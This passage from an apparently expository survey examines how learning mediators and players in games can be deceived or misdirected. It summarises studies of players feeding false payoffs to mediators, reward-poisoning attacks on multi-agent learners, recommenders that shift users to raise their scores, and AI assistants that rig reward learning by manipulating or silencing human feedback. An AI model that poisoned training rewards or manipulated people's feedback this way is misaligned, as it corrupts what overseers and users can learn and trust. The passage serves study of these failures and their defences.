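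These workers each maximised their total reward over all ten years, so they planned ahead, but only to the end of the episode. Unlike the player who stops at 59%, they had no incentive to act in ways that would change the planner's later training.

### Giving your own agent false preferences

The owner of a learning agent can do this kind of planning even if the agent can't. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who each describe their preferences to a no-regret learner and let it play for them. A truthful description lets the agent do as well as it can against the other agents, but a false one can change what those agents learn, which may benefit the owner more.

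One of their games has two firms that each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total output, and every unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. In this kind of game, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the only Nash equilibrium. If the owners declare costs of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both firms produce something, firm 1's output there is

*q*₁ = (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)/3,

and firm 2's follows from swapping the two costs. The table gives the results, with profits calculated from the true cost.

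| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 declares 3/8 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both declare 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1's owner understates the firm's cost, which leads its agent to overproduce. Firm 1 earns more as a result because firm 2's agent learns to produce less. If firm 2's output had stayed at 1/6, overproducing would have cut firm 1's profit to 1/48. Firm 2's owner has the same incentive to understate. When both owners choose their declarations strategically, they each end up declaring a cost of 2/5, and both earn less than if they had both told the truth.

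Misreporting doesn't always hurt both owners. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both gain, and in two-action games like matching pennies, the owners' equilibrium gives each the same payoff as truthful reporting.

Their paper has no mediator, but it casts doubt on an assumption behind the steering theorems. When firm 1 declares a cost of 3/8, its agent has no regret under that declared cost but does have regret under the true one, because producing 3/16 against the rival's 1/8 would earn 9/256, or about 0.035, instead of 0.031. The owner accepts this loss because the lie keeps the rival's output low. A mediator that infers payoffs from the agent's behaviour would learn the declared cost, and if it then tried to maximise welfare, it would use the wrong profits in its total.

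### Teaching the mediator the wrong game

A player can also deceive the mediator directly. Suppose a mediator for Chicken first watches how the row player responds to a cooperating partner and to a defecting one, infers the game from those responses, and then gives the best advice for that game. An honest player defects against a cooperator and cooperates against a defector, and the best advice gives it 8/3 a round. If the player instead defects in both cases, defecting looks like its dominant action. The mediator's best advice is then for the column player to cooperate, which gives the row player 4 a round.

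The row player's lie gives it 0 instead of 1 in every test with a defecting partner. After 100 such tests it has lost 100, but it gains 4/3 in every later round, so it recovers the loss in 75 rounds. If both players lie this way, both will seem to the mediator to prefer defecting whatever the other does, and both may get 0.

Game theorists study this problem in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A planner that sets payments for learning players acts as the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) examines followers who copy the behaviour of a different type of player, as the row player does in the Chicken example. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs for misleading the leader,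 under several assumptions about how the leader learns.

A leader with low regret can still be exploited by its follower. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that sees only its own rewards and a follower that knows what those rewards are. The follower picks a fixed response to each of the leader's actions, so that the leader's best action against those responses is one that suits the follower. A no-regret leader eventually learns to play that action.

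Mediators that learn payoffs by offering payments rely on assumptions that rule out such lies. In Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm, for example, tests make up a shrinking share of the rounds, so a player could lie in every test, act in its own interest afterwards, and still have average regret that goes to zero. The theorem excludes this player by requiring low regret in each test separately, but a strategic player has no reason to meet that requirement.

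*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a leader who starts without knowing the payoffs can't learn to steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg equilibrium, the best outcome the leader could reach by committing first. The leader needs further assumptions about the learner's algorithm. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) treats an agent's algorithm as a commitment the agent makes to get a better outcome from a principal. An agent's owner might therefore choose an algorithm partly because it is hard to steer.

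#### Contracts based on past behaviour

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, calculate how much an agent can earn by deceiving a principal about its abilities. The principal pays the agent according to results, and infers what the agent can do, and at what cost, from its past behavior. The agent deceives the principal by behaving exactly like an honest agent with different abilities.

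Suppose that a job is worth 10 to the principal and costs the agent 4. A principal who knows this pays 4 and keeps 6. But an agent with long-term interests can turn down every contract that pays less than 10. The principal concludes that the job costs 10, pays that much and keeps nothing, and the agent makes 6. Deng and Li prove that when the principal can't check costs, an agent can always take the whole surplus in this way. (They assume that a principal with nothing to gain or lose will offer the contract. An agent that pretended the cost was 9.9 would do almost as well without this assumption.)

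The job still gets done, so the lie only moves money from the principal to the agent. A planner that overpaid a player for cooperating would likewise only move money to that player. The planner would lose from this only if its objective included its spending as well as the players' original payoffs.

If the principal can audit costs, the agent must actually bear any cost it claims, for example by working wastefully. The agent can still secure at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small, but it has a lower limit when the agent's possible jobs don't differ too much in value.

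The model leaves out the learning process because it starts once the principal's beliefs have settled. It also assumes that the principal never suspects a lie, although a careful designer would. But Deng and Li point out that most research on learning contracts has the opposite weakness, because it assumes either a new agent in every round or a single agent that ignores the future.

### Defences and their price

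#### Making the truth pay

A mediator can choose a rule under which lying doesn't help. By the revelation principle, such rules can achieve any equilibrium outcome that a more complicated message system could, but some desirable outcomes can't be achieved by any system. Suppose that two drivers want the same slot at a crossing. The slot is worth 10 to a driver in a hurry and 2 to one who isn't, and each driver is equally likely to be in a hurry or not. A mediator that knew who was in a hurry could achieve an average value of 8. If it simply asks, both drivers will claim to be in a hurry, so it can do no better than a coin toss, which averages 6.

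If the mediator charges 2 for a slot won by claiming to be in a hurry, a driver who isn't in a hurry gains nothing by lying to win it, while one who is still comes out 8 ahead. Without payments, keeping drivers honest in this example means losing a quarter of the value.

Guresti and colleagues point out that a mediator that uses no payments, like theirs, can't in general achieve the highest possible welfare and also remove every incentive to lie or disobey.

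A rule that rewards people for honesty can stop doing so when learning agents act for them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion study that owners of no-regret agents gain in this auction by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, people bidding for themselves normally bid below their true value, but owners do best to tell their agents the truth. A designer therefore has to check the owners' incentives as well as the agents'.

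#### Limiting each player's influence

Players have little reason to try to manipulate a mediator if no single player can change its behaviour much. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) builds mediators on this idea. These mediators can only suggest actions. They can't pay anyone or enforce anything, and players may decline to use them or ignore their advice.

The obvious design is for the mediator to ask every player for its preferences, compute an equilibrium and recommend it. If all the players tell the truth, each then does best to follow its recommendation. But a player can lie or refuse to participate, and so make the mediator compute an equilibrium of the wrong game or a different equilibrium of the right one. This can greatly change what the mediator recommends to the other players, even in a game where no player's action has much effect on the others.

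Kearns and colleagues therefore require *joint differential privacy*, meaning that a change in one player's report can only slightly change the probabilities of the advice the mediator gives to all the others. The others then behave almost the same way whether that player lies or tells the truth. An honest player is already advised to play close to its best response to that behaviour, so it can gain very little by lying.

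If the mediator can verify players' preferences, this method reaches an approximate correlated equilibrium in any large game. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar result for congestion games, such as choosing a route through traffic, when players can lie about their preferences. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) extends this result to games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

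In a large game, one player's action changes any other player's payoff by at most a small amount, λ. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not large in this sense, because one player's choice changes the other's payoff by 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Having only two players also makes it hard to limit how much one player's report affects the advice to the others. If one report may change the probability of any such advice by at most about 10% of its value, and the mediator tells the column player to yield half the time after one report from the row player, it can do so at most about 55% of the time after any other report. The mediator can therefore hardly use the row player's report, which is half of all the information in a two-player game, to advise the column player.

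With many players, the mediator needs only totals. A common way to hide one driver's report is to add random noise to the count of drivers who want each road. Under the same 10% limit, the noise averages about 10 drivers, which is 1% of a group of 1,000 but far larger than any count in a group of two.

Relying on large groups also has drawbacks. The equilibria are approximate, and the error disappears only as the number of players grows. The designer can't choose which equilibrium the mediator selects, and Kearns and colleagues argue that strong welfare guarantees are computationally infeasible for general large games. Their theorems cover only one player lying at a time, so a large group that coordinated its reports could still have a big effect.

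#### Reacting more slowly, or not at all

A mediator can make manipulation less attractive by delaying its response. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that auction researchers often use delays or process bids in batches for this reason. They usually describe far-sighted bidders with a discount factor, which measures how much value a reward loses with each round of waiting.

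Suppose that a lie lowers a player's payoff by 1 each round until the mediator responds and raises it by 1 each round after that. If the player values a reward 1% less for each round of delay, the lie is worthwhile only if the mediator responds within 68 rounds. At 0.1%, the limit is 692 rounds. To deter more patient players, the mediator has to respond more slowly, which also delays corrections to its own mistakes.

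The extreme case is a fixed rule, such as a permanent bonus of 1.1 for cooperating in the payment example. The row player would then get 4.1 for full cooperation and 4 for defecting. The planner would pay 1.1 a round for complete cooperation, instead of 1.77 for cooperation 59% of the time. But it has to keep paying after cooperation has become normal, when an adaptive planner would start to save money. If the players expect it to reduce the bonus at that point, they again have a reason to hold back cooperation.

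The designer also needs to know that a bonus just above 1 is enough, and players who will receive the bonus have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. One solution is to train the mediator on one group and freeze it before another group uses it. The first group then gains little by lying, but the rule can't adjust if the second group is different. Freezing a rule also leaves its loopholes in place. If Zheng and colleagues had fixed their tax schedule once training ended, the workers could still have shifted income from year to year.

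#### Training against players that look ahead

A mediator can learn to withstand manipulation only if players try to manipulate it during training. In *The AI Economist*, the workers planned over ten tax years, so the planner learned its tax rates while the workers were shifting income. To prepare a mediator for the player who stops at 59%, its training would also have to include players who care about rewards that arrive after the mediator's next updates.

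This takes a lot of computation, because testing one such strategy means running the mediator's training long enough to see how it responds. A run in the 2018 simulations lasted 4,000 episodes, so a player that tried 1,000 strategies, each against a new copy of that planner, would need four million episodes for a game with only two actions.

The mediator would still be trained only against the tricks its training players had found. Zheng and colleagues also tested tax schedules on people, who played a simplified version of the economy for money. Some blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The trained planner's schedule still did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity, but these tricks targeted other players, not the tax system.

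## How a mediator can misdirect the players' training

A mediator can also lead players to a bad outcome even when no player tries to exploit it. This can happen because its score or goal is wrong, because training rewards it for changing the players instead of improving their results, or because the players behave differently from those it trained with.

### A score that counts the mediator's own payments

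In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 in total and mutual defection gives them 2. If a planner can pay each player up to 3 and its score is the players' total, including its payments, then mutual defection with 3 paid to each player scores 8, more than the 6 for mutual cooperation without payments.

This planner could score 12 by paying 3 to cooperators only, because both players would then cooperate, but gradient steps leave it stuck at 8. While the players cooperate 25% of the time, raising the payment for defecting by 1 immediately adds 0.75 per player to the score, and raising the payment for cooperating by 1 adds only 0.25. Raising a payment also affects what the players learn next, but this changes the score by only 0.07 if their learning step is 1, so the payment for defecting rises about twice as fast. Even if both payments reach the cap of 3, defecting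 still earns each player 1 more than cooperating, so both defect.

Leaving payments out of the score removes this error. Mutual defection then scores 2 however much the planner pays, so the planner gains nothing by paying for it. Baumann and colleagues score their planner this way. The prediction that training ends at 8 is based on this worked example, not on an experiment.

#### What the sum of payoffs can still miss

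A score without payments can still leave out something the players care about. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) trains a tax planner whose score is total income multiplied by an index of equality. The score ignores labour, which the simulated taxpayers dislike. Suppose two workers each earn 10 with labour they count as a loss of 2, and could earn 12 with labour they count as a loss of 6. A planner charges each of them 3 and pays 3 to anyone who earns 12. Working harder now leaves each worker better off by 1, so both do it. Total income rises from 20 to 24, but each worker's income minus the loss from labour falls from 8 to 6.

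A sum also doesn't determine each player's share. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of two farmers who share a pasture. Each farmer may graze up to 15 sheep, and the price of a sheep is √(30 − n), where n is the total number of sheep.

| Sheep grazed | First farmer earns | Second farmer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 (Nash equilibrium) | 29.4 | 29.4 | 58.8 |
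| 10 and 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 15 and 5 | 47.4 | 15.8 | 63.2 |

The last two rows have the same total, but in one the second farmer earns little more than half of what it would earn without intervention. Ma and colleagues therefore add equality as a separate requirement and choose 10 sheep each.

Adding payoffs also assumes that they are in comparable units. In Chicken, the payoffs total 6 when both players cooperate and 5 when only the row player defects. If the row player's payoffs are measured in units a third as large, its numbers triple, and the totals become 12 and 13. The planner would then teach the column player to yield.

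Even weights that correctly reflect how serious each mistake is can train a learner badly. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers a model that advises on chest X-rays. Missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so an engineer may give missed cases more weight in the model's loss. The paper proves that such weights improve the model's choices given what it has learned, but can weaken its incentive to learn. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the two weights add up to 100. With equal weights, a model that ignores the X-ray has an average loss of 25. With weights of 99 and 1, it can always answer "pneumonia" for an average loss of 0.5, so studying the X-ray can reduce its loss by at most 0.5. A planner that weights some mistakes much more heavily than others could have the same effect on its players.

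### A harmful goal

The steering theorems hold for any target equilibrium, whether it is good or bad for the players. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for targets that needn't be equilibria of the original game. In their setting, a designer changes the players' losses before each round, and each player sees only its own altered loss. Their examples include a benevolent designer who wants everyone to volunteer for a common cause and a malicious one who wants players to lose.

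The construction makes the target action dominant without changing the losses at the target itself. With *M* players, let ℓ be a player's original loss at the target, *d* the number of players who choose their target action, and ρ a margin. The player's new loss is

- ℓ − (1 − *d*/*M*)ρ if it chooses its target action, and
- ℓ + (*d*/*M*)ρ if it doesn't.

Leaving the target action therefore always increases a player's loss by (1 − 1/*M*)ρ. The designer can also keep any original loss that already favours the target more strongly than this.

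In one example, a mafia boss wants two prisoners to stay silent. Each loses 2 if both are silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner loses 1 and the other loses 5. With ρ = 1, the boss changes only the outcomes with a single confession, so that the prisoner who confesses loses 2.5 and the silent one loses 1.5. Each confession now adds at least 0.5 to a prisoner's regret, so a prisoner with total regret *R* confesses at most 2*R* times. Together the two prisoners confess at most 4*R* times. Whenever exactly one confesses, the boss's changes to the two losses add up to 5 in size, so the total change is at most 20*R*. As with the promised payments in Stag Hunt, the average change per round goes to zero.

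Mutual silence is the cooperative outcome of this game, and a planner that maximised the prisoners' welfare would aim for it too. The harm falls on the mafia's victims, who are not counted in the sum of the prisoners' payoffs.

#### Making a player lose

The construction must be able to raise and lower losses around the target, which is impossible for some targets. For example, a designer may want the row player to choose rock and the column player to choose paper in every round of rock-paper-scissors. The row player then takes the largest loss in the game.

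Ma and colleagues handle this by mixing two games. In one, the target actions are dominant. In the other, every outcome has the same losses as the target, so the row player loses whatever it does. The designer shifts weight to the second game slowly enough that the remaining advantage of the target actions, summed over the rounds, grows faster than the players' regret.

The table gives averages over five trials with EXP3.P, a no-regret algorithm for players who see only their own losses.

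| Rounds | Both prisoners silent | Designer's cost per round | Rock against paper | Designer's cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 34% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.09 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 |

The row player could break even on average in the original game by playing at random. Instead it loses most rounds, yet it has little regret because it measures regret with the altered losses, which always make rock slightly better than the alternatives. A low-regret algorithm therefore does not protect a player from someone who controls the losses it learns from.

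The designer can also use only ordinary wins and losses, drawn at random so that their averages match the altered game. This worked almost as well, with the target outcome in 88% of rounds after 10 million. Ma and colleagues point out that players would find this version harder to detect.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The designer must know the original game and control every player's loss for every joint action. The players must have low regret and accept the altered losses as their own. The result also depends on how cost is measured, since the designer pays only for changes to outcomes that occur. If the mafia boss had to pay for every altered entry in the table, it would pay 10 in every round.

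#### Poisoned training data

Computer scientists call the malicious version reward poisoning. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies players that learn from a fixed record of past games. An attacker changes the recorded rewards so that a chosen policy becomes dominant in every game consistent with the data. A linear program finds the smallest change that achieves this. The record must contain every joint action in every situation, because otherwise the attacker can't control some possible learners.

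An attacker may be able to change rewards less by attacking all the players together than by attacking each one separately. In one of Wu and colleagues' games, both players earn 3 if they both choose the first action and nothing if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first action earns 1 and the other earns 2. The first action is dominant, so an attacker who wants both players to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But suppose each player knew only its own actions and rewards. If the players chose differently in nine tenths of the records, the first action would average 1.2 and the second 1.8, so an attacker who treated each player as a separate learner would change rewards unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues note that a benevolent organisation could use the same method to raise welfare.

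Later papers vary the attacker's aim. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) makes the attacker's target the only Nash equilibrium of the game that players infer from the data. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) looks for the smallest change to the game that produces a chosen equilibrium, and leaves general-sum games to future work.

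An attacker's influence also has limits. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an attacker who changes only the players' rewards, or only their actions, can't always succeed with little tampering. For a single learner, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test that identifies some environments as safe. In those environments, an attacker can't force a particular no-regret algorithm to follow the target policy almost all the time if the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

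Limits on payments may matter less when the players are AI systems. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) observes that a designer can raise an AI agent's reward without limit and without spending money. If the agents also hold distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can implement any outcome, including harmful ones, though the paper calls its setting oversimplified.

Theorems and small simulations therefore show that a harmful mediator can succeed against learners that meet these conditions, but not how often a real mediator would have that much control.

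### Changing the players instead of improving the outcome

A learner can sometimes raise its score by changing its own future situation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study a recommendation system that predicts which articles people will click. It can improve its predictions or make its audience easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they show that adding an outer training loop can reveal it.

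One of their tests is a Prisoner's Dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more now but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The designers want a learner that considers only its current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. It fails if it cooperates, because it is then giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

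The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's learning rate. It ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A habitual cooperator earns 0 on that step and a habitual defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop favours cooperators even though each learner's own updates push it towards defecting.

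Without an outer loop, policy-gradient learners almost always passed. With population-based training they often failed, especially in large populations and with short intervals. An outer loop using policy gradients also led to failures, but only when it summed rewards over more than one step. In a separate experiment with no outer loop, ordinary Q-learning failed in three of five runs and cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A learner's current move usually matches its previous one, so Q-learning can credit current cooperation for rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

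In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, and its loss was the squared error. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable on the next step. When the first number had a variance of 1, this raised the expected loss by about 0.25 on the current step and lowered it by 1 on the next. Learners again passed without an outer loop and often failed with population-based training.

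#### Recommending articles

Krueger and colleagues ran a larger simulation in which users became more interested in topics they were shown and drifted away from a service that showed them things they disliked. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each population. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated.

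The simulation's rules guarantee some of this drift, so the important comparison is between systems with the same accuracy. The outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive.

The researchers also tried rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment would benefit another. This brought failures in the two small tests close to the level without an outer loop. However, learners in small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The rotation didn't work well in the recommendation simulation.

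None of these experiments involves a mediator, but a mediator can raise its score through a similar shortcut. If 55 of 100 people vote for a mediator's rule and 20 of its opponents then leave, the rule's share of the vote rises from 55% to 69% even though the rule hasn't improved. A designer can't forbid all influence, because a planner's task is to change what players learn. Rotating a planner through different groups after every round would also stop it from seeing how its payments affect the players' learning.

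### Changing the feedback that another agent learns from

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of influence for an agent that learns what its reward should be while acting on it. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable*, a weaker condition, if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it learns on average.

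Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same as each other | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
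| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the goals, so that it has to make the other colour win by losing. A win for white and a win for black remain equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable, but the program does better by swapping because losing on purpose is easy.

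Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. If asking the mother takes an extra 1 off the reward, the child in the last row still asks her, because doing so gives a reward of 9 instead of 1, even though the deduction lowers the reward for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do so.

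They also trained agents on a small grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. Without an answer, it remained undecided between the two careers, which gave it an expected reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it scored -0.1, while an agent that went straight for the stethoscope scored 0.9.

Their remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother, so that its actual behaviour can't change the reward's definition. However, designers must then specify much more in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

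#### When the influence comes from another agent

These definitions also apply when one agent changes what another learns. We then ask whether the first agent's policy can change the second agent's reward function, in a particular case or on average.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) gives an example with two people who each have an AI assistant. Each person wants some mixture of two vaccines, and each assistant learns which mixture from its person's feedback. One person's assistant can poison the other person so that they give no feedback. The poisoned person's assistant then learns a different goal and may make vaccines that suit the first person better.

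Ward proposes training assistants with a *shared value prior*, an assumption that all people want similar things. What the second person says then helps the first assistant understand the person it assists. For example, the first assistant will listen to the second person if listening is worth 3 to it and silencing them is worth 2.

The protection may not last. In a comment, Rohin Shah objects that once the first assistant has learned what its own person wants, it gains nothing from listening and will start manipulating. Ward accepts the objection and suggests that assistants might stay uncertain for longer if people's preferences change. The assumption may also be false, and it could encourage an assistant to interrogate people for information. Some manipulation is itself informative, because a person's response to a threat reveals something about their preferences. Ward supports the proposal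 with an example game but no experiments.

A mediator can easily interfere with feedback, because it supplies part of the players' rewards. If a planner adds 5 to the reward for cooperating and everyone cooperates, an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether cooperating would otherwise lower their reward by 1 or 4. A planner that estimates welfare from behaviour would have destroyed the evidence it needs. Ward proves an extreme version of this: if a manipulator can make people behave in any way, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, then an observer can learn nothing about what people want from their behaviour. This holds even if the manipulator never interferes, as long as the observer can't rule out that it did.

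### Players who differ from those in training

Most mediators train with one kind of player. Zhao and colleagues instead train a principal to do well against the worst plausible response:

maximise over the principal's policies [the minimum of its payoff over the players' plausible responses].

Here, a response counts as plausible if it is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of at most ε. This allows for players who make small mistakes or whose rewards differ slightly from the principal's estimates.

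Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an approximate answer takes polynomial time in *smooth* games, where self-interested play can't be too much worse than the best possible play. Their practical algorithm trains the players on a mixture of their own rewards and the opposite of the principal's. If a player sacrifices more than ε to hurt the principal, the algorithm should give more weight to that player's own reward. (As printed, the update has the opposite sign and would give it less.)

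A planner may need to offer a larger bonus when players make mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the planner gives a bonus of *b* for cooperating, each defection lowers a player's payoff by *b* − 1. A player who tolerates an average loss of 0.2 per round might still defect in up to 0.2/(*b* − 1) of the rounds. To guarantee at most 10% defection, the planner needs a bonus of at least 3, whereas any bonus above 1 is enough for a player who makes no mistakes.

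The theory is also meant to cover players who plan ahead, but its allowance for them is too large to be useful. The allowance is at least the largest absolute payoff divided by 1 − γ, where γ measures how much the players value future rewards. When γ is 1/2 or more, the allowance is at least as large as the whole range of payoffs, so every possible behaviour counts as plausible.

#### Results with unfamiliar players

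In four-player matrix games, a principal with ordinary training scored 104 on average against the kind of players it had trained with, and −232 against players that also tried to hurt it. A principal with worst-case training and ε = 50 scored 221 and −53. The results were noisy, and some runs failed to converge from bad starting points. Zhao and colleagues trained each method 20 times and kept the ten runs that scored best on a separate validation test.

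They then trained tax planners in Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy. The table shows the planners' scores with the original taxpayers and with three other kinds of taxpayer.

| Tax policy | Original | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | Much more random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 162 | 112 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 189 | 127 |
| Ordinary training | 386 | 628 | 123 | 129 |
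| Worst-case training | 375 | 646 | 164 | 131 |
| Best of all policies tested | 386 | 683 | 189 | 135 |

The paper's headline gain of 15% matches its comparison with no taxes, measured on the original taxpayers. The figures show the policy within a standard error of the best only for those taxpayers, although Zhao and colleagues claim this for every kind. Worst-case training did reduce the largest shortfall from the best policy across the six kinds of taxpayer in the study, from 35% with ordinary training to 13%. The Saez formula, which needs no worst-case training, did equally well by this measure.

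Worst-case training also requires a good simulator and a lot of computation, because the players must learn harmful responses to each policy the principal tries.

#### How much a wrong model costs

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader that infers a follower's preferences from noisy observations. The follower can mislead the leader by departing from its short-sighted best response, but the sum of its squared departures over *T* rounds can't exceed a budget *C*. In the worst case, the leader's regret under the best learning rule grows like the larger of log *T* and *C*, up to a maximum of order *T*.

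Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the leader's regret is about 14 with an honest follower and about 1,000 with a follower that has a budget of 1,000. The leader's average regret per round still goes to zero if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*. However, for a fixed learning rule, a larger budget can sometimes reduce the leader's regret.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* models a designer who wants an AI agent's actions to match the state of the world. It proves that the designer can do as well as if it knew the agent's ability and bias exactly. The result holds if more capable agents are less biased, which is itself an assumption about the players.

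### Checks for each failure

A designer can test whether a score counts payments by increasing the payments while holding the players' actions fixed. If the score rises, it is counting them. To find omitted costs and unfair divisions, the designer needs a separate record of each player's original payoff, including effort, with and without the mediator.

A mediator can successfully steer players toward a harmful goal, so the check has to examine the goal itself. The rock-paper-scissors player would find the harm by comparing its losses with those it would have under the original rules. If it could see its opponent's moves, it would also notice a problem immediately, because rock against rock would no longer be a draw. The mafia example needs a wider check that includes people outside the game.

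Krueger and colleagues test for influence as a shortcut by comparing how much the users change at equal accuracy, with and without the outer loop. A designer could also freeze the mediator and test it on new players from the original population. In the voting example, counting everyone who left as a vote against the rule would bring its share back to 55%. If the mediator learns from feedback, some of that feedback should come from people it can't affect.

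A wrong model of the players is the easiest of these failures to test for in a simulator. The designer freezes the mediator, pairs it with players that have different rewards, learning rules and planning horizons, and reports the worst result as well as the average. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one tax planner was trained on taxpayers who acted very randomly. It had the best score of any policy with such taxpayers, but it scored 104 with the original ones, less than a third of the score with no taxes.
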